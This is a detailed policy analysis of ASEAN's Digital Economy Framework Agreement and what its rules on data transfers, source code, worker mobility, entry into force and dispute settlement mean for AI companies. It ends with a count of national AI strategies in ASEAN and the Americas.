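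Whether DEFA is an agreement on AI development depends mostly on whether it provides shared computing power and funding. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a university in Cambodia or Laos could not buy from its own budget. Governments can help by building a common facility, subsidising access to commercial data centres or paying for research. The European Union, for example, lets start-ups and researchers use its publicly funded supercomputers to train AI. ASEAN's descriptions of DEFA include none of these measures. Funding is uncertain even for the AI Safety Network, a much cheaper project. CADE reports that when ASEAN's leaders launched the network in October 2025, they left ministers to work out "a sustainable funding model".

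## How do the rules on data, source code and skilled workers affect AI companies?

DEFA's general rules for digital trade may matter more to an AI company than its clauses on AI. A company that trains models needs data, often from several countries, and wants to keep its code from competitors and hire skilled workers, who are scarce in most of the region. The governments signed DEFA without releasing its text, so comparable treaties are the best guide to its wording on these subjects.

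### Moving data from one country to another

Digital trade treaties usually start with a general rule that companies may send data abroad. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement whose parties include Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, has a typical version, which requires each government to let companies transfer information, including personal information, across borders for their business. The rule covers only data that a company already holds lawfully, so it gives an AI developer no right to obtain a bank's or a hospital's records.

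The next rule limits data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Under the CPTPP, a government may not make a foreign company use local servers as a condition of doing business there. For AI companies, a storage requirement is much easier to meet than a processing requirement. If the law only requires a copy of the data to stay in the country, the company can send another copy abroad and train its model there. A processing requirement means the company needs computing power in the country.

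Both rules have exceptions. Under the CPTPP, a government may restrict data transfers for a legitimate public purpose, but the restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protection for local firms or go further than the purpose requires. Suppose a government banned all exports of health records to protect patients' privacy. Another member could argue that encryption and a strict contract with the foreign recipient would protect patients equally well. If a tribunal agreed, the ban would breach the treaty.

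The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) has similar general rules but a much wider exception, because the government that imposes a restriction decides whether it is necessary. Another member could still complain that a ban on exporting health records was discriminatory, but not that a milder rule would have been enough. It could not challenge the ban at all if the government imposing the ban considered it necessary for its own essential security interests.

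Before the signing, the digital rights organisation EngageMedia wrote on its policy tracker that the critical battle over DEFA was whether it would follow the CPTPP or RCEP on this point. The public descriptions do not show which one it follows. In June 2026, *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, a note from the British trade association techUK, predicted a ban only on "unnecessary" data localisation. That wording would fit either model, since it leaves open who decides what is necessary.

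According to Cepeda, Singapore's Gan Kim Yong said that members opening data flows in particular sectors would do so with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Privacy safeguards could require a customer's consent or a contract that binds the foreign recipient. Confidentiality safeguards could stop an AI developer from passing one bank's records to a rival. National security safeguards could keep data about power grids or military suppliers in the country. Gan was describing what willing members might do together, so these three safeguards may not be the treaty's general exceptions.

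Gan's example also suggests that the general rule on data may be fairly weak. If DEFA already required every member to allow transfers in all sectors unless it could justify a restriction, groups of members would have less need to open sectors one at a time. This is only a hint, because they might still want sectoral arrangements for practical reasons, such as common formats or faster approvals.

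Some likely influences on the text point towards stricter rules. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, sent negotiators suggestions based partly on the CPTPP. Singapore had also accepted strict terms in its 2025 treaty with the EU. *European Union and Singapore signed Digital Trade Agreement*, by Digital Policy Alert, reports that the treaty allows only restrictions that are proportionate, non-discriminatory and for legitimate public policy objectives. But Singapore could accept such terms for itself more easily than it could persuade ten other governments to do so.

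ASEAN's trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand has an e-commerce chapter, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) as *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce*, with articles on data transfers and the location of servers. But the chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, and almost none of it applies to information that a government holds or that someone processes on its behalf. If DEFA has the same exclusions, it will give little help to a company that wants to train a medical model on records from public hospitals.

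### What a government may not demand about source code

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write for a computer. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) explains that companies mostly protect it as a trade secret because copyright does not cover the logic behind the code and patents expire. The paper, a policy brief for the research institute ERIA, advised negotiators, so it does not show what DEFA's text contains.

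A typical source-code rule bars a government from requiring a foreign company to hand over its code, or give access to it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. A health ministry would normally break the rule if it let a foreign company sell a diagnostic tool only after the company gave the code to a state laboratory. A hospital could still ask for the code when negotiating a purchase, and the company could publish the code under an open-source licence. Many agreements also exclude software that a supplier writes specially for the government.

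The rule's effect on oversight depends on its exceptions. Mahusin and Prilliadi distinguish access, in which officials examine code under controlled conditions, from disclosure, which means sharing it more widely or publishing it. They also separate checks before a product goes on sale from investigations afterwards. On their account, the main agreements differ as follows:

| Agreement | Does the rule cover algorithms? | When may regulators and courts see the code? |
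|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Not mentioned | No explicit right to see it, though a government may require changes to make the software lawful |
| UK-Singapore and Korea-Singapore | Yes, if the source code expresses them | In investigations, enforcement actions and legal proceedings |
| EU-Singapore | Not mentioned | In the same cases, and also for checks before sale and for competition enforcement |
| DEPA and the upgraded ASEAN-Australia-New Zealand agreement | No binding source-code rule | The agreement sets no limit |

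It is unclear whether DEFA has a binding rule on source code. JETRO forecast that the AI provisions would not be binding, and this forecast also covers source code because JETRO put both under the same heading. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam already have a binding rule through the CPTPP, and Indonesia has one in its agreement with Australia. But the United States withdrew its source-code proposal from World Trade Organization e-commerce talks, which Mahusin and Prilliadi take as a sign that governments were reconsidering the balance between protecting companies and regulating them.

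A ban on demanding source code may also protect AI companies less than they expect. A neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Weights are not instructions that a person wrote or can read, so they probably fall outside the usual meaning of source code. It is less clear whether they count as an algorithm "expressed in" source code, because the code describes how the developer trains and runs the model, but the finished weights are normally in a separate file. A government bound only by a traditional source-code rule could therefore argue that it may still demand the weights, the training data or the results of safety tests.

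### Could a source-code rule block an audit?

In October 2025, digital rights groups, trade unions and consumer advocates wrote jointly to ASEAN's governments about DEFA. *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (Foundation for Media Alternatives, 2025), a press release from the next month, sets out their concern that the agreement could limit governments' ability to "access and audit source code and algorithms". The groups want regulators to be able to check for bias and discrimination, especially in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport. They had not seen a draft, so they were objecting to this type of clause in general. They still had reservations after the talks ended, and in September 2026 *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reported calls for ASEAN to publish the text and strengthen its protection of privacy, workers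 and governments' freedom to regulate.

A regulator can often find bias in software without seeing the source code. For example, it can give a lending model thousands of invented applicants who differ only in gender and compare the decisions. But outside testing can miss behaviour in situations nobody thought to test, and software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected test conditions and turned up the pollution controls. An inspector with access to the code has a better chance of finding code like this, or a simple instruction that sends everyone from a certain district to a slower queue.

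Newer treaties address this objection by allowing such inspection, and Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA do the same. They wanted it to ban forced disclosure of code as a condition of market access but explicitly allow regulators and courts to examine code before and after sale. They added that any protection for algorithms must not stop governments from checking high-risk systems for fairness.

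This reply works well if DEFA follows the EU-Singapore treaty, and much less well if it follows the CPTPP. A regulator bound by the CPTPP could order a change to software without having a clear right to read it first. Many exceptions also give regulators more room to inspect one company's code than to require code from every company. The exception in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, covers a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A central bank could use it if it suspected one lender of discrimination. Lenders would have a stronger case for refusing if the central bank required all of them to deposit their code before selling their software.

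Exceptions of this kind are written for public authorities, so a university researcher or consumer group that wanted to examine an AI system would still depend on national law or the company's permission. Even public agencies may be unable to use the access they keep if they employ no one who can read code, so Mahusin and Prilliadi recommend building up regulators' capacity.

Three countries have laws that such a clause could affect. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for public bodies to provide the source code or deposit it with a third party. In Malaysia, investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data, which may include code. Thai agencies can disclose trade secrets when public health or safety requires it. A treaty with clear exceptions would leave all three laws in place. The groups' objection is therefore a reasonable warning, but determining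 whether it applies to DEFA requires reading the article.

### Moving skilled workers

ASEAN lists digital talent mobility among DEFA's subjects without explaining what members have promised. They already have an agreement on temporary movement, which they signed in 2012. It covers three kinds of traveller who might work for an AI company:

- business visitors, such as a manager who comes to negotiate a sale
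- intra-corporate transferees, such as an engineer whom a company moves to its own branch
- contractual service suppliers, such as a specialist who installs a system for a foreign client

In each case, the company first checks whether the host government has opened the relevant service to that kind of worker, and for how long. It then applies for the visa and any work permit under national rules. The 2012 agreement doesn't cover people who look for a job in another member state, so a start-up in Kuala Lumpur that wants to hire a machine-learning engineer from Hanoi has to rely on Malaysian immigration law alone.

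*Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter in the OECD's review of ASEAN's digital trade, describes the practical obstacles to hiring skilled foreign workers. Employers may have to prove that no suitable local worker is available, complete burdensome applications and accept short stays. Visa standards also differ between countries. DEFA could help by introducing common application rules or a regional "tech pass", an idea others have already proposed, but officials have not announced either.

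Freer movement of skilled workers might not help the countries with the greatest shortage of AI specialists. Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.5 in Malaysia and about 0.2 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Companies in Jakarta could bring in experts from Singapore more easily, but employers in Singapore could also recruit more experts from Indonesia. The effect would depend partly on whether DEFA made it easier to work abroad on short assignments or in long-term jobs.

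### The barriers the OECD found

In the same chapter, the OECD compares ten ASEAN members, all except Timor-Leste. It combines measures of tariffs on goods that AI systems need, legal restrictions on services and foreign workers, rules on sending data abroad, and the stage each country's AI policy had reached by December 2025.

For services and workers, the OECD uses its Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which runs from 0 for a fully open market to 1 for a closed one. In 2024 ASEAN's average was 0.45 in telecommunications, against 0.17 for OECD countries, and 0.26 in computer services, against 0.18. Both ASEAN scores had fallen slightly since 2014. The index measures the law as written, so it can miss months-long delays in approving permits. It also generally records the terms a country offers to all its trading partners, not better terms that ASEAN members may give one another. The figures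 for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are from 2023.

| Country | Rules on sending data abroad | Restrictions on AI specialists | Other barriers the OECD singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Restrictive, case by case | High | None |
| Cambodia | Not yet adopted | Among the highest | Tariffs above 10%; computer services |
| Indonesia | Restrictive, case by case | Not among the four highest | Tariffs |
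| Laos | Not yet adopted | Among the highest | Tariffs; telecommunications and computer services |
| Malaysia | Allow transfers with safeguards | Not among the four highest | None |
| Myanmar | Not yet adopted | Among the highest | Tariffs; telecommunications and computer services |
| Philippines | Allow transfers with safeguards | Not among the four highest | None |
| Singapore | Allow transfers with safeguards | Not among the four highest | None |
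| Thailand | Allow transfers with safeguards | Not among the four highest | None |
| Vietnam | Restrictive, case by case | Not among the four highest | Tariffs; telecommunications |

A lack of rules on data transfers can be a drawback for AI companies. The OECD is concerned that in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, nobody can be sure how data are protected or on what terms a company may use them. A foreign bank may refuse to send customer records to such a country, even if that country's law allows the records to leave again.

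Before negotiators had finished DEFA's text, the OECD described it as an opportunity to bring national data rules closer together and open digital markets, and said an "ambitious" agreement could play an important role. DEFA would probably affect some barriers more than others. A rule on data flows could directly affect Indonesia and Vietnam. Cambodia would first need a data law, which a treaty can require, but the treaty cannot supply the officials to enforce it. DEFA would probably change tariffs on AI hardware least, because the ban on import duties reported by techUK covers digital transmissions, not machines, and ASEAN's members buy most of their advanced chips from outside the bloc.

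The OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration*, another chapter of the review, estimates that DEFA could increase trade within ASEAN by 13% to 20% and ASEAN's total trade by 3% to 4%, depending on how ambitious the agreement is. These estimates cover trade as a whole, so they are of little use for judging the effect on AI companies.

### A fraud-detection model trained on data from three countries

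A company in Kuala Lumpur that sells software for detecting fraudulent payments might want to train one model on two years of records from banks in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Each record contains an account number, an amount, a time, a shop and the phone or card the customer used. Removing names would not free the company from privacy law, because the model has to recognise when several payments came from the same account.

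Thailand is the easiest of the three. Its 2019 data protection law lets a bank send personal data abroad if the receiving country protects it adequately or if the bank uses approved safeguards, such as a contract. Thai rules accept contracts based on the ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses, standard terms that ASEAN published in 2021. The Thai bank and the Malaysian company could sign such a contract and begin, if the bank also had a legal ground for using its customers' data in this way.

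Indonesia's 2022 data protection law works similarly. The bank must check that the destination protects data at least as well as Indonesia does. If it doesn't, the bank needs binding safeguards or, failing those, the customer's consent. Under financial regulations, Indonesian banks also generally have to keep their systems in data centres inside the country unless the financial regulator approves an exception. The central bank has long required companies to process domestic payments there too. The Malaysian company may therefore need a regulator's approval as well as a contract.

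EngageMedia expects trouble in Indonesia for a different reason, but it overstates the conflict in this case when it describes Government Regulation 71 of 2019 as a local storage rule that "collides directly" with DEFA. The regulation requires operators of public-sector systems to keep their data in Indonesia, but it lets private operators store data abroad if the authorities can still supervise them, and it leaves the rules for financial companies to their own regulators.

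In Vietnam, the bank must assess the risks of the transfer and file the assessment with the Ministry of Public Security, under a data protection law that took effect in January 2026. EngageMedia also names Vietnam's Decree 53 of 2022, which requires domestic companies to store certain user data in the country. The bank would have to keep a copy in Vietnam, but the decree doesn't by itself stop it from sending another to Kuala Lumpur. Vietnam has since passed a new cybersecurity law, so the bank would have to check which of the decree's requirements still apply.

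If one of the transfers failed, the company could train a separate model in each country. It would then pay for three sets of computers, and each model would have data on only part of a cross-border crime. If a gang tested stolen cards with tiny purchases in Bangkok and then spent heavily in Jakarta, the Thai model might not flag the purchases in Bangkok. The company could reduce this problem by training the models locally and combining only their weights, but that is harder to build and can still leak information about customers.

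DEFA's effect on these transfers, once it is in force, depends on the wording of its data rule:

- **If the exception resembles the CPTPP's,** Indonesia and Vietnam would have to show that their restrictions go no further than necessary. Indonesia might find this difficult if its regulators could supervise the bank equally well with guaranteed access to data held in Malaysia. Singapore and Australia use that solution for financial data in their digital agreement.
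- **If the exception resembles RCEP's,** little would change, because each government would decide what is necessary. All four countries in this example are already parties to RCEP.
- **If DEFA excludes financial services,** the data rule might not help the company at all. The 2019 Agreement on Electronic Commerce has such an exclusion in its provisions on data transfers and server location.

The four governments could also agree on a narrower arrangement for fraud data, along the lines of Gan's example. They would have good reason to, because online scams cross borders and DEFA already includes cooperation against them. The arrangement could specify which fields a bank may share, how long the company may keep them and which regulator may inspect the system.

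Under Vietnam's AI law, a foreign supplier of a high-risk system needs a local contact. If the system must pass a mandatory conformity check, the supplier also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative. If the Vietnamese authorities asked for source code during that check, the company could object only if DEFA, or another treaty between the two countries, protected code at that stage. The CPTPP already binds both Malaysia and Vietnam. Two engineers could travel to Hanoi to install the system under the bank's service contract if Vietnam had opened that service to foreign suppliers, but they would still need permission from Vietnam's immigration authorities.

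Based on the available descriptions, each country would also continue to decide what a bank may do with customer records, how much risk its regulators accept from an AI system, and who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

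## When does the agreement take effect, and can it be enforced?

DEFA is due to take effect on 13 May 2027. Whether it binds all 11 members from that day depends on each government's domestic approval and on final clauses that were still unpublished when the ministers signed. If a member later breaks a commitment, the others will probably have to rely on a dispute procedure that ASEAN's members have avoided using, and the AI provisions may be exempt from it.

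### From signature to entry into force

A treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, usually some time after it is signed. Singapore's trade ministry said DEFA would enter into force 180 days after signing, according to Cepeda, and Ranosa-Joshi gives the same figure. Counting 180 days from 14 November 2026 gives 13 May 2027.

The "early 2027" in some reports seems to be the target for the first projects, not the date the agreement takes effect. The headline of Cepeda's article says the agreement starts then, but the article itself gives early 2027 as the target for the projects. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, hoped to have a few of them ready by the time the agreement came into force. Governments can prepare a payment link or a shared form before a treaty binds them, so the projects and the agreement can have different dates.

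For ASEAN, 180 days would be quick:

| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN goods agreement | February 2009 | May 2010 | 15 months |
| ASEAN investment agreement | February 2009 | March 2012 | 37 months |
| ASEAN e-commerce agreement | January 2019 | December 2021 | 34 months |
| ASEAN services agreement | October 2020 | April 2021 | 6 months |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) | November 2020 | January 2022 | 13 months |
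| Upgraded ASEAN-China agreement | October 2025 | Due December 2026 | 13 months |
| DEFA | November 2026 | Due May 2027 | 6 months |

The goods and investment agreements also mentioned 180 days, but as a deadline for every member to finish its domestic procedures. Members missed the deadline, and neither agreement took effect until the last government had finished. The services agreement took effect exactly 180 days after the last signature. The Singaporean ministry's wording suggests that DEFA follows the services agreement. If it follows the goods and investment agreements instead, 13 May is only a target.

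### What happens to a member that has not ratified

Marie Sherylyn Aquia, the Philippine trade official, said at a briefing in March 2026 that the Philippines would have to ratify DEFA, Cruz reported in BusinessWorld. A state ratifies a treaty by confirming that it accepts what it has signed. Aquia expected the agreement to take effect in 2027.

Approval procedures differ between members. Singapore's government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament. In the Philippines, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but the president can approve an "executive agreement" alone. Aquia did not specify which DEFA would be. If it is a treaty, the Philippines could take much longer to approve it. The Senate did not approve RCEP until February 2023, more than two years after the signing, and the agreement took effect for the country that June, 17 months after it did for the first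 group of members.

No member is known to have ratified DEFA by early December 2026. PortCalls' *ASEAN finalizes agreement to unlock $2T digital economy* reported in June that governments were starting the legal steps required before signing, which are separate from ratification. JETRO, the Japanese trade agency, warned in November 2025 that provisions on data flows or market access could delay approval in Indonesia and Vietnam, and forecast entry into force in late 2027 or 2028. A delay in Indonesia is plausible, since its parliament approved the 2019 e-commerce agreement only in September 2021. ASEAN's upgraded trade agreement with China also suggests a longer wait. ASEAN was still pressing for its ratification in June 2026, eight months after it was signed, according to The Nation's *ASEAN concludes DEFA talks to boost digital trade by 30% by 2030*.

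There are three plausible outcomes for a member that has not ratified by 13 May:

- **Everyone waits.** If DEFA needs all 11 ratifications, one late parliament postpones it for the whole region.
- **The others go ahead.** DEFA takes effect among the members that are ready, and a late member's rights and duties begin when it notifies ASEAN that it has finished. ASEAN has used this arrangement in its services protocols.
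- **A minimum number is enough.** RCEP took effect once six ASEAN members and three of the other signatories had ratified.

If the others go ahead, the late member still has some obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. A government that had signed DEFA could delay passing a privacy law, but would find it harder to justify a new ban on electronic contracts. If it and a member that had ratified DEFA were both parties to the 2019 agreement, that agreement would normally still govern their dealings.

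Much of the legal work may also come after ratification. VCCI's article notes that each member must write its commitments into national law and regulations. Some governments do this before they ratify, so that they are not in breach on the first day, and others do so afterwards. A treaty can therefore be in force in a country without companies there noticing any change.

### Moving at different speeds

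The governments planned for unequal progress from the start. In September 2023, they approved a mandate for an agreement that would be "structurally flexible" and take account of members' readiness (ASEAN, 2023). An agreement can do this in two main ways, which affect the slower countries differently.

One option is for all members to accept the same obligation but give the poorer ones more time to apply it. ASEAN did this with tariffs on goods. Its six richer members at the time removed nearly all of their tariffs by 2010, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had until 2015, and until 2018 for some products. RCEP has a similar arrangement for data. Its rule on the location of servers doesn't apply to Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar for five years, and they can have three more if needed.

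The other approach, known in ASEAN as "ASEAN minus X", lets a smaller group of members start without the rest, who can join if and when they choose. Gan's description of DEFA fits this approach.

Before the talks ended, Fulcrum's *Two-Tiered DEFA Needs A Coherent Strategy For Implementation* (2025) predicted that DEFA would give less prepared members more time. The article, by an analyst at a Singaporean research institute, favours this over ASEAN minus X, which could leave countries outside the first group further behind. It is less certain about which members should get more time. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have the lowest total scores on ASEAN's index of digital integration, but a country can do well on one part of the index and badly on another, as Thailand does. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN after the article appeared, would also have a strong claim, because only 41% of its people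 use the internet, compared with an average of 64% in Asia and the Pacific.

Officials have not announced any transition periods. JETRO expected the less developed members to need five to ten years. If that period began in May 2027, it would end between 2032 and 2037. That is later than the 2030 date in the forecast DEFA's supporters cite most often, that the agreement could help the region's digital economy reach $2 trillion by then.

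### The first projects

The three first projects that Gan suggested, on payments, business identities and trade documents, need different amounts of legal preparation.

Payments are the furthest along, and they show how a small group can grow. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026) describes how ASEAN's central banks adopted a common policy for cross-border retail payments in 2019 and then connected their national systems in pairs. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed a joint initiative in 2022, and other members joined later. A visitor from Jakarta can now pay a stall in Bangkok by scanning its QR code with an Indonesian banking app. By mid-2025, such payments across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had totalled about $105 million, which is very little for economies of that size. ASEAN plans to have a fully integrated network by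 2030.

The central banks did all this without DEFA. Rafitrandi and Setiawan conclude that ASEAN can cooperate well where it has strong institutions, but that other parts of the digital economy lack them. A treaty will therefore not be enough for digital identities or data if no agency has the authority and staff that the central banks have for payments.

A digital identity for businesses would let a buyer in Manila check that a supplier in Hanoi is a registered company. The governments would have to connect their company registers and agree on what an entry proves.

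Electronic trade documents require more changes to the law. When goods travel by sea, the holder of the bill of lading, traditionally a sheet of paper, can collect the cargo. An email attachment cannot replace the paper, because anyone can copy it and two people could claim the same container. A country needs a law that recognises one controllable electronic record as equal to the paper. The United Nations has a model law for this, and JETRO reports that DEFA is aligned with it. If only the exporting country has such a law, the traders may still need paper in the importing country.

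Gan acknowledged that differences in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness would make DEFA hard to implement, and said officials were working on plans. Singapore will chair ASEAN when the agreement is due to take effect. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced in June 2026 that Singapore would use the year to improve arrangements for moving data across borders and bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together, according to Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Teo also promised more investment in shared language models and governance toolkits. Singapore could pursue these plans as chair without DEFA.

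### How one member would bring a complaint against another

The 2019 e-commerce agreement, which DEFA replaces, is the best guide to DEFA's dispute clause. It refers disputes to the 2004 Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism "or its successor" (ASEAN, 2019). ASEAN's investment agreement uses the same protocol, so this is ASEAN's usual procedure for economic treaties. Members signed a revised version of the protocol in December 2019.

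Suppose DEFA uses this procedure and has a firm rule on data transfers that covers financial services. Indonesia then refuses to let a bank send payment records to the fraud-detection company in Kuala Lumpur. The company cannot bring a case itself, because only governments can. It would have to persuade the Malaysian government, which would weigh the company's losses against its wider relations with Indonesia. If Malaysia went ahead, the case would follow these steps under the 2004 rules:

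1. Malaysia requests consultations. The two governments have 60 days to settle the matter, and they can ask for a mediator at any point.
2. If the talks fail, Malaysia asks ASEAN's senior economic officials to appoint a panel, normally of three independent experts. The officials must do so unless all of them, including Malaysia's, agree not to.
3. The panel hears both sides and decides whether the refusal breaches the agreement. It has 60 days to report, or 70 in exceptional cases.
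4. Either side can appeal on points of law to an appellate body.
5. If Indonesia loses, it has 60 days to comply, unless the parties agree on longer.
6. If it does not comply, the governments negotiate compensation. Should that fail, Malaysia can ask for permission to suspend benefits of equal value, for example by raising tariffs on some Indonesian goods.

The second step is unusual for an organisation that decides by consensus, because Indonesia could not block the panel. The most Malaysia could win, though, is a change to Indonesia's rule. The panel cannot strike down an Indonesian regulation, impose a fine or award the company damages. Higher tariffs on Indonesian palm oil or coal would put pressure on the Indonesian government, but they would also raise costs for Malaysian buyers and would not deliver any payment records.

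### Are the AI provisions exempt?

DEFA can probably be enforced, although only its text can settle the question. The 2019 agreement exempts only its article on cooperation from dispute settlement. If DEFA treats AI as a subject for cooperation, as the governments planned in 2023, and repeats that exemption, no member could bring a case over another member's failure to act on AI.

The exemption might make little practical difference, because a panel would rarely find a breach of such a clause anyway.

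Exempting the rules on data or source code would matter much more, and there are precedents for that too. RCEP excludes its whole e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement. In *Implementation options for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, the trade scholars Elsig and Polanco Lazo (2025) explain that such exclusions are common because digital trade changes quickly, touches on national security and is subject to very different national rules. The annex to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) exempts the rules on data transfers and server location from arbitration, while DEPA's weak article on AI remains subject to it. The paper mistakenly describes DEPA as limiting dispute settlement to a few subjects, including data flows.

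If DEFA copied DEPA here, Malaysia could hold consultations with Indonesia about the payment records but could not ask for a panel. Companies would then have to treat the data rule as a political promise. JETRO advises Japanese firms to treat the protection of source code the same way. The four members that belong to the CPTPP could instead use that agreement's dispute settlement against each other, because it covers data rules.

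### A procedure that members avoid

ASEAN's members took no cases to a panel in the two decades after they signed the 2004 protocol, and they had not used its 1996 predecessor either. Elsig and Polanco Lazo find that governments seldom use the procedures in regional trade agreements to enforce commitments, but ASEAN's use is low even by that standard.

Southeast Asian governments' dislike of suing one another is only part of the explanation, because they have brought cases against each other at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Singapore filed the WTO's first complaint, in 1995, against Malaysia over plastics imports. Thailand fought the Philippines there for more than a decade over taxes and customs values for cigarettes, and Vietnam won a case against Indonesia over steel duties. For these disputes, the governments chose a forum with an experienced secretariat, a large body of earlier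 rulings and many other countries watching.

DEFA's members could not bring disputes over most of its digital commitments to the WTO, because the WTO rules on goods and services contain no general right to transfer data and no ban on demanding source code. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A member with a serious complaint under DEFA would have to negotiate a settlement or use ASEAN's dispute procedure, which has never been used.

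Negotiation is more likely than a formal dispute. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* expects DEFA to depend more on coordination between regulators, training and phased implementation than on formal disputes. Before the text was final, Elsig and Polanco Lazo recommended committees with clear mandates that would bring in data-protection, competition, customs and finance authorities. They also recommended a fund to help the poorer members, modelled on one that supports the WTO's agreement on customs procedures. Such a committee could question Indonesia about the payment records every few months, with much less political friction than a panel would cause.

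### Does flexibility empty the obligations?

One argument for flexibility is that every member had to accept the text. A strict treaty with one timetable would have required Laos and Timor-Leste to promise what they could not yet deliver, or Singapore to accept weaker commitments that they could meet. VCCI's article acknowledges that some will see the right to opt out as a weakness, but argues that it allows progress among countries with very different starting points. Fulcrum's analyst likewise thought that separate timetables could keep DEFA from becoming a "lowest common denominator" agreement. The best practical evidence for flexibility is the payment network, which grew from a few bilateral links.

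JETRO argued the opposite, predicting "significant carve-outs and exemptions weakening binding commitments", with Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam keeping their existing restrictions on data. Companies would then face the same national rules as before, in addition to the treaty. Rafitrandi and Setiawan are more hopeful about DEFA, but they note that the region's governments have often failed to carry out ambitious digital strategies consistently, and say the promised gains depend on ratification and enforcement.

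Extra time to comply is different from open-ended terms, though both sides tend to treat them as the same kind of flexibility. Extra time leaves the obligation intact. If Cambodia has until 2032 to pass a data law, anyone can check in 2032 whether it has done so, and ASEAN's tariff schedules worked this way. Compliance can't be checked like this when an exception lets a government decide for itself what is necessary, or when members may join an initiative whenever they like. JETRO's criticism is strong against these open-ended forms but fairly weak against a fixed transition period. DEFA appears to contain at least one open-ended form, since Gan described initiatives that members can join later and mentioned no date by which they must.

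## How many countries in ASEAN and the Americas have a national AI strategy?

Six of ASEAN's 11 members have a national AI strategy. In the Americas, at least nine of the 35 states have one, and figures from a regional index released in October 2026 suggest that 19 do. A November 2026 commentary contrasted ASEAN's new agreement with the Americas on the ground that most countries there have no national AI strategy. That is true only if 17 or fewer of the 35 states have one, so a count of 19 would make it false.

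A fair comparison should use the same definition of a national AI strategy in both regions, which is a published plan for AI that a national government has adopted and that covers the whole country. This excludes drafts, advisory groups' recommendations, and general digital strategies with a few pages on AI. Older plans are harder to classify because later governments may have ignored them, so it makes sense to count active and lapsed plans separately.

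### ASEAN's members

ERIA found in 2025 that six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies. The same six had them in late 2026, although one strategy was out of date.

| Country | Document | Year | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | National AI Strategy 2020–2045 | 2020 | Running |
| Malaysia | National AI Roadmap 2021–2025 | 2021 | Period over; action plan for 2026–2030 announced |
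| Philippines | National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 | 2024 | Running |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0 | 2023 | Running |
| Thailand | National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027 | 2022 | Running |
| Vietnam | National strategy on AI to 2030 | 2021 | Running, alongside an AI law |
| Cambodia | Draft National AI Strategy 2025–2030 | 2025 | Not known to be adopted |
| Brunei, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | No adopted plan known | | |

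The six documents differ in authority and scope. Thailand's cabinet approved its strategy, and Vietnam's prime minister issued his country's as a formal decision. A technology agency published Indonesia's without a presidential regulation to back it, and a year later the government merged the agency into a new research body. The Philippine trade department produced that country's roadmap, which is mostly about industry. All six still count as national strategies because a national authority published each one as a plan for the country.

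Malaysia's status is doubtful. If its expired roadmap doesn't count and its new action plan is not yet in place, ASEAN's total drops from six of 11 members to five, less than half. If Cambodia has since adopted its draft, the total goes up by one. The claim that most ASEAN members have a strategy therefore holds by only one country, which matters when comparing ASEAN with other regions.

The six countries with a strategy have about 88% of ASEAN's population, according to United Nations estimates for 2025. Leaving out Malaysia lowers that to 83%, a smaller change than in the share of countries. Indonesia alone has about 41% of the population. Of the members without a strategy, only Myanmar has more than 20 million people.

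### The Americas, country by country

No official list covers all of the Americas. The best regional source, the Latin American AI Index (ILIA in Spanish), leaves out the United States, Canada and most of the Caribbean. The table shows the national plans that can be identified by name, with lapsed and draft documents at the bottom.

| Country | Document | Year | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
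| Brazil | Brazilian AI Plan 2024–2028 | Proposed 2024, final version 2025 | Running |
| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | 2017, second phase 2022 | Running; work on a new strategy began in 2025 |
| Chile | National AI Policy | 2021, updated 2024 | Running |
| Colombia | National AI Policy | 2025 | Running to 2030 |
| Costa Rica | National AI Strategy 2024–2027 | 2024 | Running |
| Cuba | Strategy for the development and use of AI | 2024 | Running |
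| Dominican Republic | National AI Strategy | 2023 | Running |
| United States | America's AI Action Plan | 2025 | Running |
| Uruguay | National AI Strategy 2024–2030 | 2024 | Running |
| Argentina | National AI Plan | 2019 | Lapsed; the next government did not carry it out |
| Mexico | AI strategy | 2018 | Lapsed when the government changed that December |
| Peru | Draft strategy for 2021–2026 | 2021 | Draft only |

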